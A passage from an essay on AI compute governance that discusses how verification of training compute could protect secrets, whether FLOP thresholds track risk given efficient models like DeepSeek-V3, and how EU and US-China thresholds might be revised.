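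Even totals can reveal a lot. Monthly accounts would show how often a company starts large experiments, and records of broken chips would show how reliable a country's computing is. An accurate inventory of China's chips would also show Washington how well US export controls work. The other side can keep all of this data and analyse it again in five years with better AI. War on the Rocks therefore calls for verification systems that separate the finding on compliance from all other information, and that let the inspected country confirm what the inspectors collected and kept. It says that whether this can work against a determined state is conjecture.

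Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptographic proofs can already reassure outsiders without exposing a model's weights or data. Zero-knowledge proofs are still far too slow to cover a whole frontier training run, but sampled proofs or a sealed cluster that reports only "pass" or "fail" would also reveal much less than giving an inspector access to the files. A one-word answer is too short to leak weights that fill hundreds of gigabytes, but Baker and colleagues warn that a few kilobytes could be enough to leak an algorithm.

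Zero-knowledge methods work well for keeping the contents of a declared run secret. They don't hide that the run took place, when it started or how large it was, because a duty to declare exists to reveal those facts. They also can't rule out a hidden cluster elsewhere. The pressure for more access is greatest after a mismatch, when the two sides trust each other least. Zero-knowledge methods would therefore narrow the dispute without ending it, and the remaining disagreement would look much like the one over test-ban inspections in 1963.

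Some people think the secrets are less valuable than governments assume. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand one another's general technical metrics, so publishing them would hardly change the balance between the two countries. This is plausible for the approximate compute of a released model but less so for unreleased models, and it doesn't cover military use. As a more encouraging precedent for disclosing the location of clusters, Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

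### Whether compute is worth counting

Verifying training compute is useful only if compute is related to risk, and critics say that connection is getting weaker. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, its main training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered Llama but not DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek reports that its model did better on most tests.

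Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's output, creates a similar gap. So does post-training, which can improve a model's abilities considerably using a fraction of the original compute. The EU treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the developer of a new one only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold would be 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but a company could change the model's behaviour substantially with far less.

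Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training compute grows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. It cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. If compute keeps doubling every six months, this tenfold increase would offset only about 20 months of growth.

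The first argument for using compute is practical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists three advantages: large runs need visible infrastructure, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted. Baker and colleagues compare compute with other things a verifier might track. Datasets and algorithms take up little space and are easy to hide, and electricity has many other uses. High-end AI chips are specialised, and large numbers of them take up a lot of space.

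More efficient methods help large developers as well as small ones. A company with ten times as many chips can use the same methods, and it will usually be first to reach new abilities. Baker and colleagues don't expect any limit to keep a particular ability out of reach forever, since chips and algorithms both improve. They think verification should help governments understand what the largest runs can do in time to prepare defences, before the same abilities become cheap to develop.

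Compute works fairly well for ranking this year's runs and deciding which ones deserve a closer look, and a developer can't easily dispute the number, but it works badly as a measure of danger that stays valid for ten years. EU law partly accounts for this by letting the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or reach. That would be difficult in a treaty between rivals, because two governments can agree on how many FLOP a run took much more easily than on whether the resulting model is dangerous.

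Even if compute claims can be verified, the threshold for declaring a training run would still need revising. If it never changed, developers would have to declare more ordinary runs each year, while increasingly capable models could be trained below it. The AI Act already has a procedure for the European Commission to propose a new threshold. In an agreement between the United States and China, the two countries would have to negotiate every change, and whichever was ahead in efficient training would have a reason to keep the old threshold.
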